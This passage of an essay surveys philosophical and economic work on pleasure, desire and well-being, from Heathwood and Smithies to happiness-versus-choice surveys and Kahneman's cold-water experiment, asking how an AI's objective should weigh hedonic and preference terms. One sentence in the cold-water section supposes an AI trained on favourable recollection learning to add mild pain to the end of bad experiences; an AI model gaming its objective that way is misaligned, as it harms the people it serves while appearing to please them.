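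The refrigerator example is weaker evidence than it first appears, because she may be judging the earlier hours by comparison with the silence instead of remembering how they felt. Heathwood and the philosopher Fred Feldman have answered the argument in very different ways, but Bramble (2020) argues in *Unknown pleasures* that both answers fail. If unnoticed displeasure exists, an AI that learned only from what people say and choose could easily miss it.

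Bramble still has to explain why sunbathing and cold beer don't seem to share a feeling. People can overlook an unpleasant noise for hours, so they might overlook a shared feeling too, although that also makes it harder to confirm that the feeling is there. The philosopher Roger Crisp, whose 2006 view Bramble quotes, proposed that enjoyable experiences share a more general quality, that of feeling good, much as experiences of red and of blue are both experiences of colour even though the two have no hue in common. Bramble objects that experiences of colour are alike because they are all visual, whereas pleasant experiences can involve any of the senses, or just emotions.

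Crisp had earlier taken the other side. His draft *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) considers Shelly Kagan's suggestion that pleasantness is like loudness, which varies across sounds that otherwise have little in common. Crisp replied that people can hear loudness but can't find any such common property in pleasures, and he settled on a desire account. He reached opposite conclusions by examining his own pleasures, which suggests that introspection won't resolve the question.

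### Massin's objections

Massin (2008), in *The Irreducibility of Pleasure to Desire*, argues that people can want unpleasant states for their own sake. Someone who has done wrong may want to feel guilty, and some depressed people want to feel pain because they think they deserve it. Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which a person wants to feel pins and needles because the sensation is interesting. He replies that she has given a reason, so she doesn't want the sensation for its own sake. He could say the same about someone who wants to feel guilty because they deserve it. But by this test people would want very few things for their own sake, and a critic may suspect that those are simply the things they enjoy.

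Massin also denies that anyone can want what they already have. Heathwood's counterexample is a miser who says he wants his dirty car right where it is, standing in the rain. Massin replies that the miser either means he is satisfied with where the car is, which isn't a desire, or wants it to stay there, which is a desire about the future. Heathwood regards this as mostly a dispute about words, since people can obviously take some favourable attitude to what they have. That seems fair, but the attitude he describes looks more like liking than like the wanting that gets people to act, which is what an AI tries to identify when it infers desires from behaviour.

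A further problem is the order of explanation. People would naturally say that they want to be in a hot bath because it is pleasant, and would find it odd to say that it is pleasant because they want to be in it. Heathwood partly agrees. Someone may want a bath in advance because she expects it to be pleasant, which on his theory means that she expects to want the sensations once she has them. But he accepts that while she is in the bath, it is pleasant because she wants the sensations. He accepts this odd-sounding order for the sake of a theory that explains what pleasures have in common.

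### Pain that people do not mind

The people with pain asymbolia whom Tomasik discussed feel pain but don't mind it. Bramble mentions a similar report from a lobotomized patient.

Patients with asymbolia say they are in pain but don't want it gone. They are a counterexample to the simplest desire account of pain, on which a sensation is painful just because the person wants it gone. Heathwood had already abandoned that account because people want to be rid of a mild itch although it isn't a pain. His theory is instead about unpleasantness, which he argues is what matters morally. He imagines a careful torturer who dresses her victims in itchy wool and won't let them scratch, feeds them rotten food, and holds their heads under water. She may cause no pain in the strict sense, but a rule against inflicting pain is surely meant to cover her. Asymbolia supports his shift from pain to unpleasantness,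 though it also suggests that he was wrong to treat all pains as unpleasant sensations.

It is much less useful for deciding between the theories of unpleasantness, because the patients seem to lack both the bad feeling and the wish for the pain to stop. Heathwood can point to the missing wish, and Bramble and Crisp to the missing feeling, but the patients' behaviour doesn't show which absence explains the other. A patient who sincerely said that the pain felt as awful as ever, but had no wish for it to end, would be strong evidence against Heathwood. Critics have read the lobotomy report as such a case. Defenders of attitude theories reply that the patient must at least dislike the pain, and Bramble prefers to base the argument on unnoticed experiences.

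An AI whose objective counts pleasure and pain separately would have to avoid treating every pain signal as suffering. People with pain asymbolia, for example, report feeling pain but not being bothered by it. The AI should still keep such a patient's hand off a hot stove, but to prevent the burn rather than to prevent suffering from the pain.

### Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, tries instead to explain desire in terms of pleasure. He first argues that satisfied desire isn't enough for pleasure. His example is Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it. She is watching a game on television in a bar, and when the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him to leave it on. She wants to watch the game and knows she is watching it, but she feels completely numb.

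In Smithies's example, Barbara keeps watching because she hopes to start enjoying it, so Heathwood could reply that she doesn't want to watch for its own sake. Smithies could avoid this reply by dropping that detail. Heathwood could also appeal to the distinction he draws in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) between being genuinely attracted to something and wanting it in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed to try to get it. In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, Heathwood extends the desire account to happiness, and Smithies takes him to rely there on desires that involve feeling. Smithies answers that Barbara's desire does involve feeling, since satisfying it would normally please her. If Heathwood counted only desires that please people whenever they believe them satisfied, his theory would be close to trivial.

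Smithies proposes that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines having it, or displeasure when one imagines not having it. The greater the pleasure, the stronger the desire. He says "imagines" rather than "believes" because a person may stop wanting something on learning that they will get it. Charlotte, for example, wants to see the game again only as long as she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance.

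The theory also separates desire from behaviour. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees, without wanting to hear anything. An AI that learned only from his behaviour would conclude that he wanted radios on, but Smithies says he has no such desire, because the thought of them being on gives him no pleasure. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain has unusual effects. In Smithies's version, the pain feels as bad to him as it would to anyone, but it moves him to keep holding his hand over a flame. Smithies thinks he wants the pain to stop, but an AI that inferred his desires from his movements would conclude that he wants it to continue.

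A common objection is that people enjoy imagining things they don't want, such as leaving their family to live alone in the woods. Smithies replies that the daydreamer does want this a little, but wants to stay much more. However, Smithies measures a desire's strength by how pleasant it is to imagine what is desired, and life in the woods may be more pleasant to imagine than another week of family routine. His reply probably depends on how much it would hurt the daydreamer to imagine losing the family.

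Smithies says that depression *masks* Barbara's disposition to feel pleasure, meaning that she still has the disposition but the depression blocks it. He acknowledges that it is hard to explain how masking a disposition differs from removing it. An AI that asked the depressed woman to imagine an afternoon with friends would face the same difficulty, since she might feel nothing whether her desire for company was blocked or gone.

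### The three violinists

In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) builds on Smithies's work but takes no position on what desire is. He asks which attitudes make things good or bad for people, and describes three violinists playing at a party. Newbie expects nobody to listen and would be thrilled if they did. Diva takes an attentive audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck wants only her fee. All three are so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone is listening.

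Newbie and Diva both prefer to have the guests' attention. Pallies thinks attention is very good for Newbie but does little for Diva, while being ignored is very bad for Diva but hardly matters to Newbie. For example, attention might raise Newbie's wellbeing from 0 to 10 and Diva's from −10 to 0. Each prefers it by 10 points, so a system that recorded only that preference couldn't distinguish the two cases. A fuller ranking might help, since Diva would presumably rather stay at home than be ignored. But preference scores have no natural zero, and an AI that gives more weight to preventing harm than to providing benefits must be able to identify whether Newbie or Diva stands to be harmed.

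Pallies uses people's feelings to set the zero point between good and bad. When an attitude makes something good or bad for a person, it does so because she is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in that thing. This view differs from hedonism because the audience itself is good for Newbie, in addition to any pleasure she gets. It also differs from Heathwood's theory, on which an audience she never notices doesn't benefit her.

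Pallies holds that approving of something doesn't make it good for you if you take no pleasure in it. Eva walks to work through a park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She believes the walks are good for her and values them, but has never enjoyed them or felt pleased about them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if this belief faded. The case is persuasive partly because so little depends on the walks. If the man who visits his father every Sunday and comes home low also takes no pleasure in the visits, or even in the thought of having gone, Pallies's view implies that his preference doesn't make the visits good for him. An AI could still keep his Sundays free, but it would need a reason other than his well-being, such as respect for his choice.

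### Scores for an agent

Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, starts with a formula for satisfied preferences. If *a* is an agent at a particular moment, *h* is the actual history of the world and *u* is a utility function the agent might have, the agent's score is

U_a = Σ_u P(u | a)·u(h)

For each utility function the agent might have, the formula measures how well the world satisfies it and weights the result by the probability that the agent has that function. The probabilities come from Bayes' theorem, P(u | a) = P(a | u)·P(u)/P(a), where P(a | u) reflects how well suited the agent is to pursuing *u*.

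Oesterheld's hedonistic variant counts only what the agent believes about the satisfaction of those preferences. It replaces u(h) with its expected value given the information in the agent's physical make-up, including the brain:

H_a = Σ_u P(u | a)·E[u(h) | a]

His example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.9 to a utility function about nature and 0.1 to one about having a comfortable home. Nature is actually doing well, at 0.8, but everything Anna has read and seen suggests 0.2. Her home scores 0.5, and she knows it. Then

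U_a = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

H_a = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23

If Anna learned the truth, both scores would be 0.77, because the gap between them depends only on what she doesn't know or gets wrong. Designers who added the two scores with a weight q would therefore be deciding how much it matters whether people believe they have what they want, not how much it matters that they feel well. If the AI concluded from the depressed woman's behaviour that she wanted to be alone, and she knew she was alone, both scores would be high despite her misery. Heathwood's theory would reflect her misery because it counts her wish not to feel as she does. Oesterheld's formula could too, but only if the AI included that wish among her preferences.

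Oesterheld acknowledges other defects in the formula. People can't use some of the information in their brains, and they use some of it badly. Suppose Bob knows accident statistics that imply a 0.01% chance of his dying in a car crash next year, but he puts the chance at 0.0001% because he thinks he is a better driver than most. He is then happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although a lottery winner's joy fades long before the belief in having won. Oesterheld suggests giving more weight to recent changes in belief, or to whatever the person is currently thinking about.

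Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts instead from how brains learn what to pursue. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict which situations lead to reward. Someone assaulted on a particular street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there, much as a learning program lowers its estimate for situations that came before a bad result. Sotala suggests that the good or bad feelings people attach to concepts carry at least some of these predictions. Sotala defines human values as concepts that people have come to value for their own sake because those concepts cover situations that were rewarding in the past. An AI could learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings the person attaches to concepts, and use that map to infer the person's preferences.

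Wanting and liking are distinct processes in the brain, and Sotala defines values mainly by liking, because wanting a thing without liking it looks more like a compulsion than a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. He would also have the AI judge its actions by the person's values, so that it wouldn't alter the person's brain to make them easier to satisfy unless the change fit those values.

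However, feelings can spread in ways that people would not endorse. Sotala mentions that someone who turns down trips to the zoo for fear of snakes may become anxious about any situation where an invitation might come up. A map of that person's feelings would show invitations as bad, and the depressed woman's map might show visitors as bad for similar reasons. Sotala hopes the AI could predict how people would resolve such conflicts by reflecting on them, but admits that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

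### How many terms an objective needs

If Heathwood is right, an objective that already counts everything people want about their experiences while they are having them needs no hedonic term, and adding one would count each pleasure twice. But U_p, as Harsanyi or Armstrong understands it, follows a person's considered preferences instead. The hospice nurse wants not to feel distress during her shift, but on reflection she wants to work it. Heathwood's theory adds up the strengths of her desires as she has them, and the total could weigh against working the shift. Designers who also wanted to give weight to her considered view would need another term for it, and would have to choose a q again, this time between what she wants at the moment and what she wants on reflection.

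Bramble, Crisp and Massin all treat pleasure as something other than satisfied desire, so a separate term for pleasure and pain would measure something that preferences could miss, but this doesn't show that an AI's objective should include one. Someone who thinks people's preferences determine what is good for them can agree that pleasure is a distinctive feeling and still count it only as much as those people care about it. The hardest case for this position is unnoticed displeasure, such as displeasure from a background noise, because nobody has a preference about a particular noise they don't know they are hearing. Idealised preferences would probably cover this case, since most people would want the noise to stop if they knew about it.

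Smithies's theory is also compatible with two terms. Barbara's desire to watch the game depends on pleasure she is disposed to feel, but she feels none now, so an AI could give her what she wants without making her feel any better. Pallies counts the things people take pleasure in, and he is also confident that pleasure is good in itself. An objective based on his view would therefore have a hedonic term and a term for those things, and perhaps further terms, since he allows that knowledge or achievement may be good whatever people feel about them. In assessing well-being, it would also give no weight to preferences that don't depend on pleasure or displeasure, which could change U_p more than adding a hedonic term would.

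Sotala's AI could use a single ranking derived from people's feelings, but its designers would have to decide which feelings to use. The depressed woman may dread visitors when she thinks about them. Sotala suggests that when the AI is unsure about an outcome, it should predict how rewarding the person would find living with that outcome. On that basis, the AI might predict that she would be glad her friends had come.

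## What people choose when happiness conflicts with other aims

If people always preferred whatever would make them happiest, an AI that satisfied their preferences would treat them much as one that maximised their pleasure would, and designers would hardly need to choose q. The man who visits his father every Sunday is a counterexample, but a single invented case doesn't show how common such people are. Economists have tried to find out, because they too want to know whether happiness can stand in for preferences.

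### Two views of happiness in economics

Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy, but people can't buy lower inflation. Some economists have therefore estimated how much unemployment people would accept in exchange for lower inflation by comparing how strongly unemployment and inflation affect *subjective well-being*, meaning people's own reports of how happy or satisfied they are. The estimate reflects people's preferences only if they would make the same trade-off when choosing.

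*Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010) describes a disagreement among economists about how happiness relates to preferences. Many who use happiness surveys treat the answers as a measure of utility, meaning what people would choose if they knew how happy each option would make them. Others, including Miles Kimball and Robert Willis, and Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, treat happiness as one of several things on which utility depends, so even a well-informed person will sometimes give up happiness for something else. Both groups take preferences as the standard. Someone who thinks that policy should simply maximise happiness could accept either view, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that this person would still want to know when people pursue happiness on their own and when a policymaker would have to step in.

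Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, divide felt happiness into elation and baseline mood. Elation is a short-lived response to news about how far people will get what they want from life. Baseline mood lasts longer, and people value it much as they value health or entertainment. They often knowingly accept a worse mood for another goal, day after day and without regret.

Suppose a woman gets a job she has wanted for years, is overjoyed for a few weeks, and then feels about the same as before. If happiness were utility, the job would no longer benefit her. In Kimball and Willis's view, her joy was evidence of how much she wanted the job, and it faded because the news got old. An AI that inferred preferences from feelings would have to distinguish fading joy from a fading preference, or it would conclude that she no longer cared about the job.

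### More sleep or more pay

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people to find out whether people choose what they think will make them happiest. The sample had three groups: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. The surveys used 13 scenarios, each with two options, but no respondent saw all 13.

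One scenario offered two jobs that differed only in hours and pay. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours left time for only about six. Most respondents said which job they thought would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. Some versions asked about life satisfaction, or about feeling happy during a typical week, instead of a happier life. Since each person answered both questions with the same beliefs about the jobs, a false belief about either job can't explain a difference between the answers.

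| Group | Same job for both questions | Happier with sleep, would choose pay | Happier with pay, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

In every group, most people would choose the job they expected to be happier in. Nearly all the rest would choose the better-paid job although they expected to be less happy in it. If these answers were careless, more people would have chosen the worse-paid job while expecting to be happier in the better-paid one. The student figures exclude the 8% who expected to be equally happy in either job.

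Across all the scenarios, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time on average. Asking the same person what they would choose and what would make them happier may have encouraged some people to give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. So asking the same people both questions may have created about a third of the gap, but probably not all of it.

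Some people would give up happiness for money or entertainment rather than for something nobler. In Denver, 14% thought they would be happier in a career that left a legacy but would choose one with a higher income, and only 2% gave the opposite answers. In another scenario, 12% expected to be happier doing their duty but would go to a concert instead, while 7% expected to enjoy the concert more but would do their duty.

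The average of 83% also depends on how much the researchers offered in exchange for happiness. Some of the Denver patients saw the legacy scenario with three different incomes. Among those who favoured the income option more as the income rose, about 12% chose against their expected happiness at any given income, but 22% did so at one or more of the three. Someone who wouldn't give up sleep for an extra $60,000 might well give it up for $200,000. So the share of people who would never trade away happiness is smaller than the share who declined one particular trade.

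### What else they wanted

The Cornell students also rated the options in ten scenarios on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, romance, fun and comfort. Benjamin and colleagues found that expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in the students' choices within scenarios. The other eleven aspects together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. With all twelve included, a one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

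Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, though a few other things also mattered. The exact weights are less certain, because they changed with the order of the questions, and aspects near the top of the list got larger weights. The researchers suspect that happiness looks more important than it is because they didn't measure some other aspects. If a student wants something that makes her happy but that she also wants for other reasons, and the survey doesn't ask about it, the analysis attributes its whole effect on her choice to happiness.

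In a small follow-up, students compared a world in which women have gained wider political and economic freedoms with one in which they haven't. Significantly more students chose the freer world despite expecting to be less happy in it than chose the less free world despite expecting to be less happy there. These students seem to want women to be free for reasons other than their own happiness, much as Yudkowsky wants real discoveries.

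All of these choices were hypothetical, and it is easy to choose an exhausting job when you don't have to do it. The same researchers therefore looked for a decision that people had to live with.

### Where to train as a doctor

Medical students in the United States finish their training in a hospital residency that lasts three to seven years. Each student sends a ranked list of programmes to a national clearinghouse, which matches students with hospitals. The matching procedure gives nearly all students a reason to rank the programmes honestly, and they usually think about the list for months.

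In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three co-authors surveyed 561 of these students between the deadline for the lists and the release of the results. The students gave their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on expected happiness, life satisfaction and nine features, such as prestige and social life. The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted in the real rankings and in expected happiness.

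The next table gives the resulting odds for two programmes that are identical except that one scores 20 points higher on a single feature. Odds of 50% mean that the feature makes no difference.

| Feature with a 20-point lead | Chance of ranking that programme higher | Chance of expecting to be happier there |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% |
| Desirability for one's partner | 63% | 52% |
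| Future career prospects | 65% | 54% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% |

The students cared about prestige when they chose, but didn't expect it to make their days any happier. They also gave their partners' wishes much more weight in the ranking than in their forecasts of their own happiness.

Students who picked a prestigious hospital were not just postponing happiness, as far as they could foresee it. A residency is a few hard years at the start of a long career, so someone who believes people only want happiness could argue that these students expected to be happier later. The researchers tested this by asking students how happy they expected to be during the residency, in the first ten years afterwards, in the rest of their career, and in retirement. They combined the four forecasts using the weights that best predicted the students' rankings, which gave the argument its best chance. The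 resulting trade-offs were still far from those in the students' real choices.

Only about 18% of the students who received the survey completed it. Students might also have rated their first choice as the happiest because they had just ranked it first, but that would understate the difference between happiness and choice. More basically, the study measured the happiness students expected, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

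### What a happiness survey measures

When people say how satisfied they are with their lives, they may be judging more than how pleasant their lives feel from moment to moment. In the Denver survey, people chose against expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and against expected feelings during a typical week 17% of the time. When the medical students rated two programmes differently for life satisfaction, they preferred the higher-rated one in 77% of pairs, compared with 71% for happiness on a typical day. The figure was 80% when they placed each programme on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

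So the questions that are least about feelings seem to match choices best. The title of another paper, *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, suggests one explanation. People may think about money and standing when they place themselves on the ladder, which would bring their answers closer to their choices. If so, the ladder is a poor measure of pleasure and pain, and a designer who used it for U_h would be adding a second, rougher copy of U_p to the AI's objective.

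People answering questions about their happiness may also be reporting on their families. For *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered common questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Respondents differed in the period they considered and whether they included their families, and they often interpreted the questions differently from how researchers assume. According to a 2023 review of this research by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" came closest of the questions in use to measuring how a person felt at a particular time.

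Researchers can also ask about trade-offs directly, by describing two lives that differ in a few respects and asking people which they would prefer. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) did this with about 4,600 Americans. Happiness and life satisfaction mattered a lot, but so did family, health, security, values and freedoms. The most important personal item was "the overall well-being of you and your family", followed by the happiness of one's family and one's own health. The most important item overall was living in a country free from corruption, injustice and abuse of power.

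A larger survey had similar results. For *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million such choices, covering 126 aspects of well-being, from 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Family relationships again stood out. In slides from January 2024, Benjamin and colleagues list the ten aspects with the greatest weight, including the happiness of "you and your family" and the ability to protect one's loved ones.

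These surveys come close to measuring how much pleasure counts inside U_p. However, their items overlap, since a family's well-being presumably includes its happiness, so an AI that added them all up would count the same thing several times. Respondents also chose between descriptions of lives, and many may never have thought about the trade-off before.

### The experience machine

In all of these surveys, the option that promised less happiness offered something else that might bring happiness in a way people hadn't considered. Nozick's experience machine is meant to rule this out by guaranteeing complete happiness for life.

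But people may refuse to plug in for bad reasons, such as doubt that the machine will work, unease about the tank, or a preference for the life they are used to. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed the choice. He asked people to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and that they could stay in it or leave for reality. When he told them that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay. When he told them only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 46% did. When he told them that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did.

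If most people cared a great deal about living in the real world, more of them should have left when leaving did not mean going to prison. De Brigard suggested that they were showing *status quo bias*, a tendency to favour what one already has. The same bias would explain why people refuse to plug into Nozick's machine, and their refusal would then be weak evidence about the value of reality.

Later experiments have given this explanation some support. The philosopher Dan Weijers described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so both were equally familiar to him. When asked which life would be best for him from then on, people split fairly evenly, with slightly more choosing the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to plug into a machine, so part of the resistance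 seems to be to the equipment.

The prison result is the least informative, because someone can care about reality and still care more about staying out of prison. The Monaco result is harder to interpret. Half the participants turned down a life that most people would expect to be very pleasant, which would be odd if they wanted only pleasure. They may not have wanted to lose their children and friends, even simulated ones. Calling this a bias assumes that it is a mistake to be attached to one's own life, but that life may be what many people care about most.

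De Brigard's experiment therefore weakens the claim that people value reality for its own sake more than it weakens the claim that they value things other than pleasure. If the reluctance to move were only inertia, it would probably disappear from people's idealised preferences, but a short questionnaire can't show whether it would. Because the answers split evenly, an AI that serves individuals can't assume that a particular person would refuse or accept the machine.

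### Small choices and big ones

An AI that can't learn someone's preferences directly might use the happiness the person expects as an approximation. This would work very well for choosing groceries. As a check on their method, Benjamin and colleagues offered the Cornell students an apple or an orange. Among students who expected one fruit to make them happier, only 5% chose the other, and those 5% didn't lean towards either fruit. The researchers think most of people's decisions may be of this kind.

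The approximation did worst on decisions that the researchers had modelled on ones students called important, such as whether to follow a passion or take a more practical career path. In that scenario, 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would take the practical path, and 3% gave the opposite answers. Expected happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

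The errors would also run in predictable directions. Seven scenarios set more money against goods such as sleep, time, a shorter commute, or being near friends or family. In all seven, people favoured the money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. An AI that went by predicted happiness would therefore tell too many people to turn down the better-paid job. Judging by the medical students, it would also give too little weight to what a person's partner wants. Asking people more often how happy they expected to be would not correct these errors, because the forecasts leave out part of what they want.

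High rates of agreement can hide this, because two measures that give quite different weights to pay and sleep will still agree about a job that offers more of both. In 16% of the pairs of programmes that the medical students compared, one programme was at least as good as the other on all nine features, and in many more, one was probably better on most of them. People are more likely to want an AI's advice when each option is better in some ways and worse in others, which is when the two measures are most likely to disagree.

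Whether these disagreements count as errors by the AI depends on who is right. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues, who found similar gaps in earlier experiments, think people choose badly because they give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. If they are right, an AI that talked someone out of the $140,000 job would be helping them.

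When the researchers asked the Cornell students about any choices they had made against their own expected happiness, only 7% said these might have been mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. To see whether weak willpower was to blame, the researchers also asked some respondents what they would *want* themselves to choose. This differed from what they thought they would choose in 28% of cases, but purpose, family and the other aims still mattered when the researchers analyzed these answers instead. People who routinely undervalue their own feelings might give the same answers. But an AI that gave pleasure and pain enough separate weight to change these decisions would overrule many people who knew they were giving up some happiness and thought it was worth it.

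## Where wanting, liking and remembering come apart

The surveys comparing choice with happiness relied on people's predictions of how happy they would be, which can be wrong. If those predictions are often wrong, people's preferences may leave out pleasure and pain that they care about, and an AI that learned those preferences would leave them out too. The AI could learn from what people pursue, how they remember earlier experiences, or how they expect to feel, but each of these can mislead it.

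### Wanting without liking

People mostly pursue what they enjoy, but the brain appears to handle wanting and liking separately. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount how experiments on rats changed their minds about the brain chemical dopamine. Like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, they had thought it produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex.

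Rats can't report what they enjoy, so researchers judge it from their facial reactions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react in much the same way. Experimenters put a sweet solution straight into rats' mouths, so that the rats didn't have to do anything to get it. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank of their own accord, but they still reacted to sweetness normally. If dopamine produced pleasure, they should have stopped licking their lips. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly without seeming to like it any more than before.

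Facial expressions are only indirect evidence of feelings, and Robinson and Berridge put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction rather than conscious enjoyment. A hedonic term is meant to score what people feel, so human evidence matters more. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes normally even when they are apathetic about getting them. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge eat. Some patients also crave much more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

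Robinson and Berridge explain addiction in the same way. In their theory, first published in 1993, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly more reactive to anything they associate with the drug. They want the drug more and more, while their enjoyment of it stays the same or fades. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more as time went on but liked it about as much as ever, which fits the theory. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or a second button for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted they had pressed the two buttons equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

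An AI that inferred preferences from behaviour would conclude that these users preferred the cocaine button. But many people with an addiction sincerely want to quit, and an AI that followed their idealised preferences would help them quit without counting pleasure and pain separately. The research is a good reason not to trust behaviour alone, but a much weaker reason to count pleasure separately. Scoring enjoyment could make things worse, because the drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder still liked drinking. An AI that measured their pleasure only while they drank would encourage them to drink.

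Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, which not everyone accepts. The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues think that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, an AI could learn about their pain from their choices. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that coming off cocaine can cause only modest and fairly brief symptoms. Other critics regard drug use as a choice like any other, since users can resist for a while and respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge grant this, but think that intense wanting can distort a choice without removing it, as starvation does.

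The most extreme evidence comes from rats that somewhat resemble Tomasik's imaginary pig, which wanted to be tortured. Researchers stimulated the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever they came across a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally learn to avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats climbed over a barrier to reach it and touched it repeatedly. The stimulation doesn't increase liking, and the shocks apparently remained unpleasant.

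It isn't clear that people ever strongly want something while expecting no pleasure at all from it. Relying on Berridge, Garson (2016) reports in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* that there seemed to be no well-documented case of this. In their review, Robinson and Berridge say only that it may be possible in a few extreme cases of addiction.

Liking may be only a rough estimate of longer-term value. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, in *Liking as an early and editable draft of long run affective value* (2022), treats the pleasant taste of food as a quick guess at its nutritional value. Digestion is too slow for an animal to learn from it which bite did it good, so taste gives immediate feedback that the animal can revise later. When taste and nutrition conflict, Dayan thinks nutritional value should take precedence. That seems right for an animal trying to survive. But it doesn't follow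 that a person gains nothing from enjoying a drink sweetened with saccharin, because how much pleasure matters to the person feeling it is a separate question from what it evolved to do.

### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed it to about 15 °C. Most students still found the extra 30 seconds painful, but distinctly less so. The experimenters varied which trial came first, and afterwards asked each student which he would rather repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69%, chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one plus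 30 more seconds of discomfort.

The students had also turned a dial to show their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. Their discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and fell by 2.65 on average during the extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial didn't cause the preference.

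Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In one study, people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, taken every five minutes. They judged the sequence 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second sequence contains more total discomfort, but the average of its peak and end is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, compared with 8 for the first.

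An AI that learns which experiences people would repeat, and plans around that, would choose the longer trial for most of these students. An AI trained to make people look back favourably on their day could go further and learn to add mild pain to the end of a bad experience, even when it could have ended the experience instead.

The students probably wouldn't thank an AI for giving them the extra pain they chose. None of them mentioned any advantage that made it worthwhile, and one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. So the students most likely preferred less pain but misremembered which trial involved less. An AI could correct this by showing them their own dial readings. It would need that record of their feelings, but would use it to find out what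 they prefer.

A hedonic term would matter only for someone who saw the readings and still chose the long trial, perhaps because a better memory seemed worth half a minute of discomfort. It is hard to see why an AI should overrule that person. Kahneman and colleagues describe a harder case in medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but those who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally choose to repeat the longer one. Both groups are well informed in some sense, so asking what a person would want with full information may not settle which preference the AI should follow.

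### Colonoscopies

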